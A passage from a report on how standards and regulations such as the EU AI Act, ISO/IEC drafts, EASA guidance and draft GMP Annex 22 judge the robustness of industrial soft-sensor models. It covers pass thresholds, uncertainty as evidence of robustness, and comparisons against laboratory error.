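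The draft lets engineers decide whether a model passes based on how far its performance drops under a disturbance, the share of test cases it fails, or the estimated probability that it violates a requirement. Like degradation, a limit on the drop can favour a poor model. On the transformer data in SensorFault-Bench, a limit of 0.10 on the rise in squared error would pass the GRU and fail PatchTST, although PatchTST was more accurate even with the fault. A plant should therefore also limit the error itself.

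In another passage, ISO/IEC suggest that a model is robust if its repeated predictions under Monte Carlo dropout vary little and stay fairly stable for most inputs. Low uncertainty is weak evidence that a soft sensor is robust, because a frozen input can make the predictions agree more while the error grows, as in the artificial process.

DIN SPEC 92001-2 describes a process for assessing robustness in any field. Windmann and colleagues found both it and the ISO/IEC overview too general for an engineer to work out which tests to run on industrial time series.

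The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance in its 2024 concept paper. It asks applicants to define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, test the model's stability and robustness, and monitor whether the model stays within the domain. The card's idea of an operating domain comes from this paper. Windmann and colleagues consider the full guidance too extensive for industrial models that are not high-risk. The extra work may well be justified for a model that can shut down a pressure vessel.

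### Should the thresholds be fixed?

None of these laws or standards sets a general numerical limit for a soft sensor's error, coverage or degradation. A single limit would be hard to justify because the acceptable error depends on how the prediction is used. An error of 2 grams per litre may be harmless halfway through a fermentation but costly when operators are deciding when to harvest. A limit strict enough for a safety shutdown would rule out many useful forecasts, and relaxing it to suit most forecasts would make it dangerously loose for a shutdown. Legislators would also struggle to keep limits current as models and sensors improve.

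However, open thresholds give providers a lot of freedom to judge their own work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. Without common limits or tests, two suppliers can test their soft sensors against different faults at different strengths and both declare them "appropriately" robust, so a buyer cannot compare the two products.

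Under the ISO/IEC draft, developers should normally set thresholds at the start of a project, but they may instead set them during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. A developer could then choose a threshold that the model is already likely to pass. The draft requires a written justification, but an assessor would need to know the plant well to challenge it.

Regulators can also tie the threshold to current practice. According to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22*, the draft annex requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This prevents a manufacturer from choosing an arbitrarily low standard, but how strict the standard is depends on what the model replaces. If a soft sensor replaces a laboratory test, it has to match the laboratory's accuracy. If it only provides estimates between tests, the fair comparison is with the last laboratory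 result, which may be many hours old and is much easier to beat.

The difference between a soft sensor's result and the laboratory's includes the laboratory's own error. If both have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 grams per litre, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. An engineer who required that standard deviation to be at most 0.5 would reject a soft sensor that is just as accurate as the laboratory. Repeat analyses of the same sample can show how much of the difference comes from the laboratory's random error.

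Regulators could also standardise the tests and let each plant set its own pass mark before seeing the results. Suppliers would report the error in physical units for a common set of faults, such as a frozen probe or a two-day gap in the data. The Commission could support this through its duty under Article 15 to encourage benchmarks.
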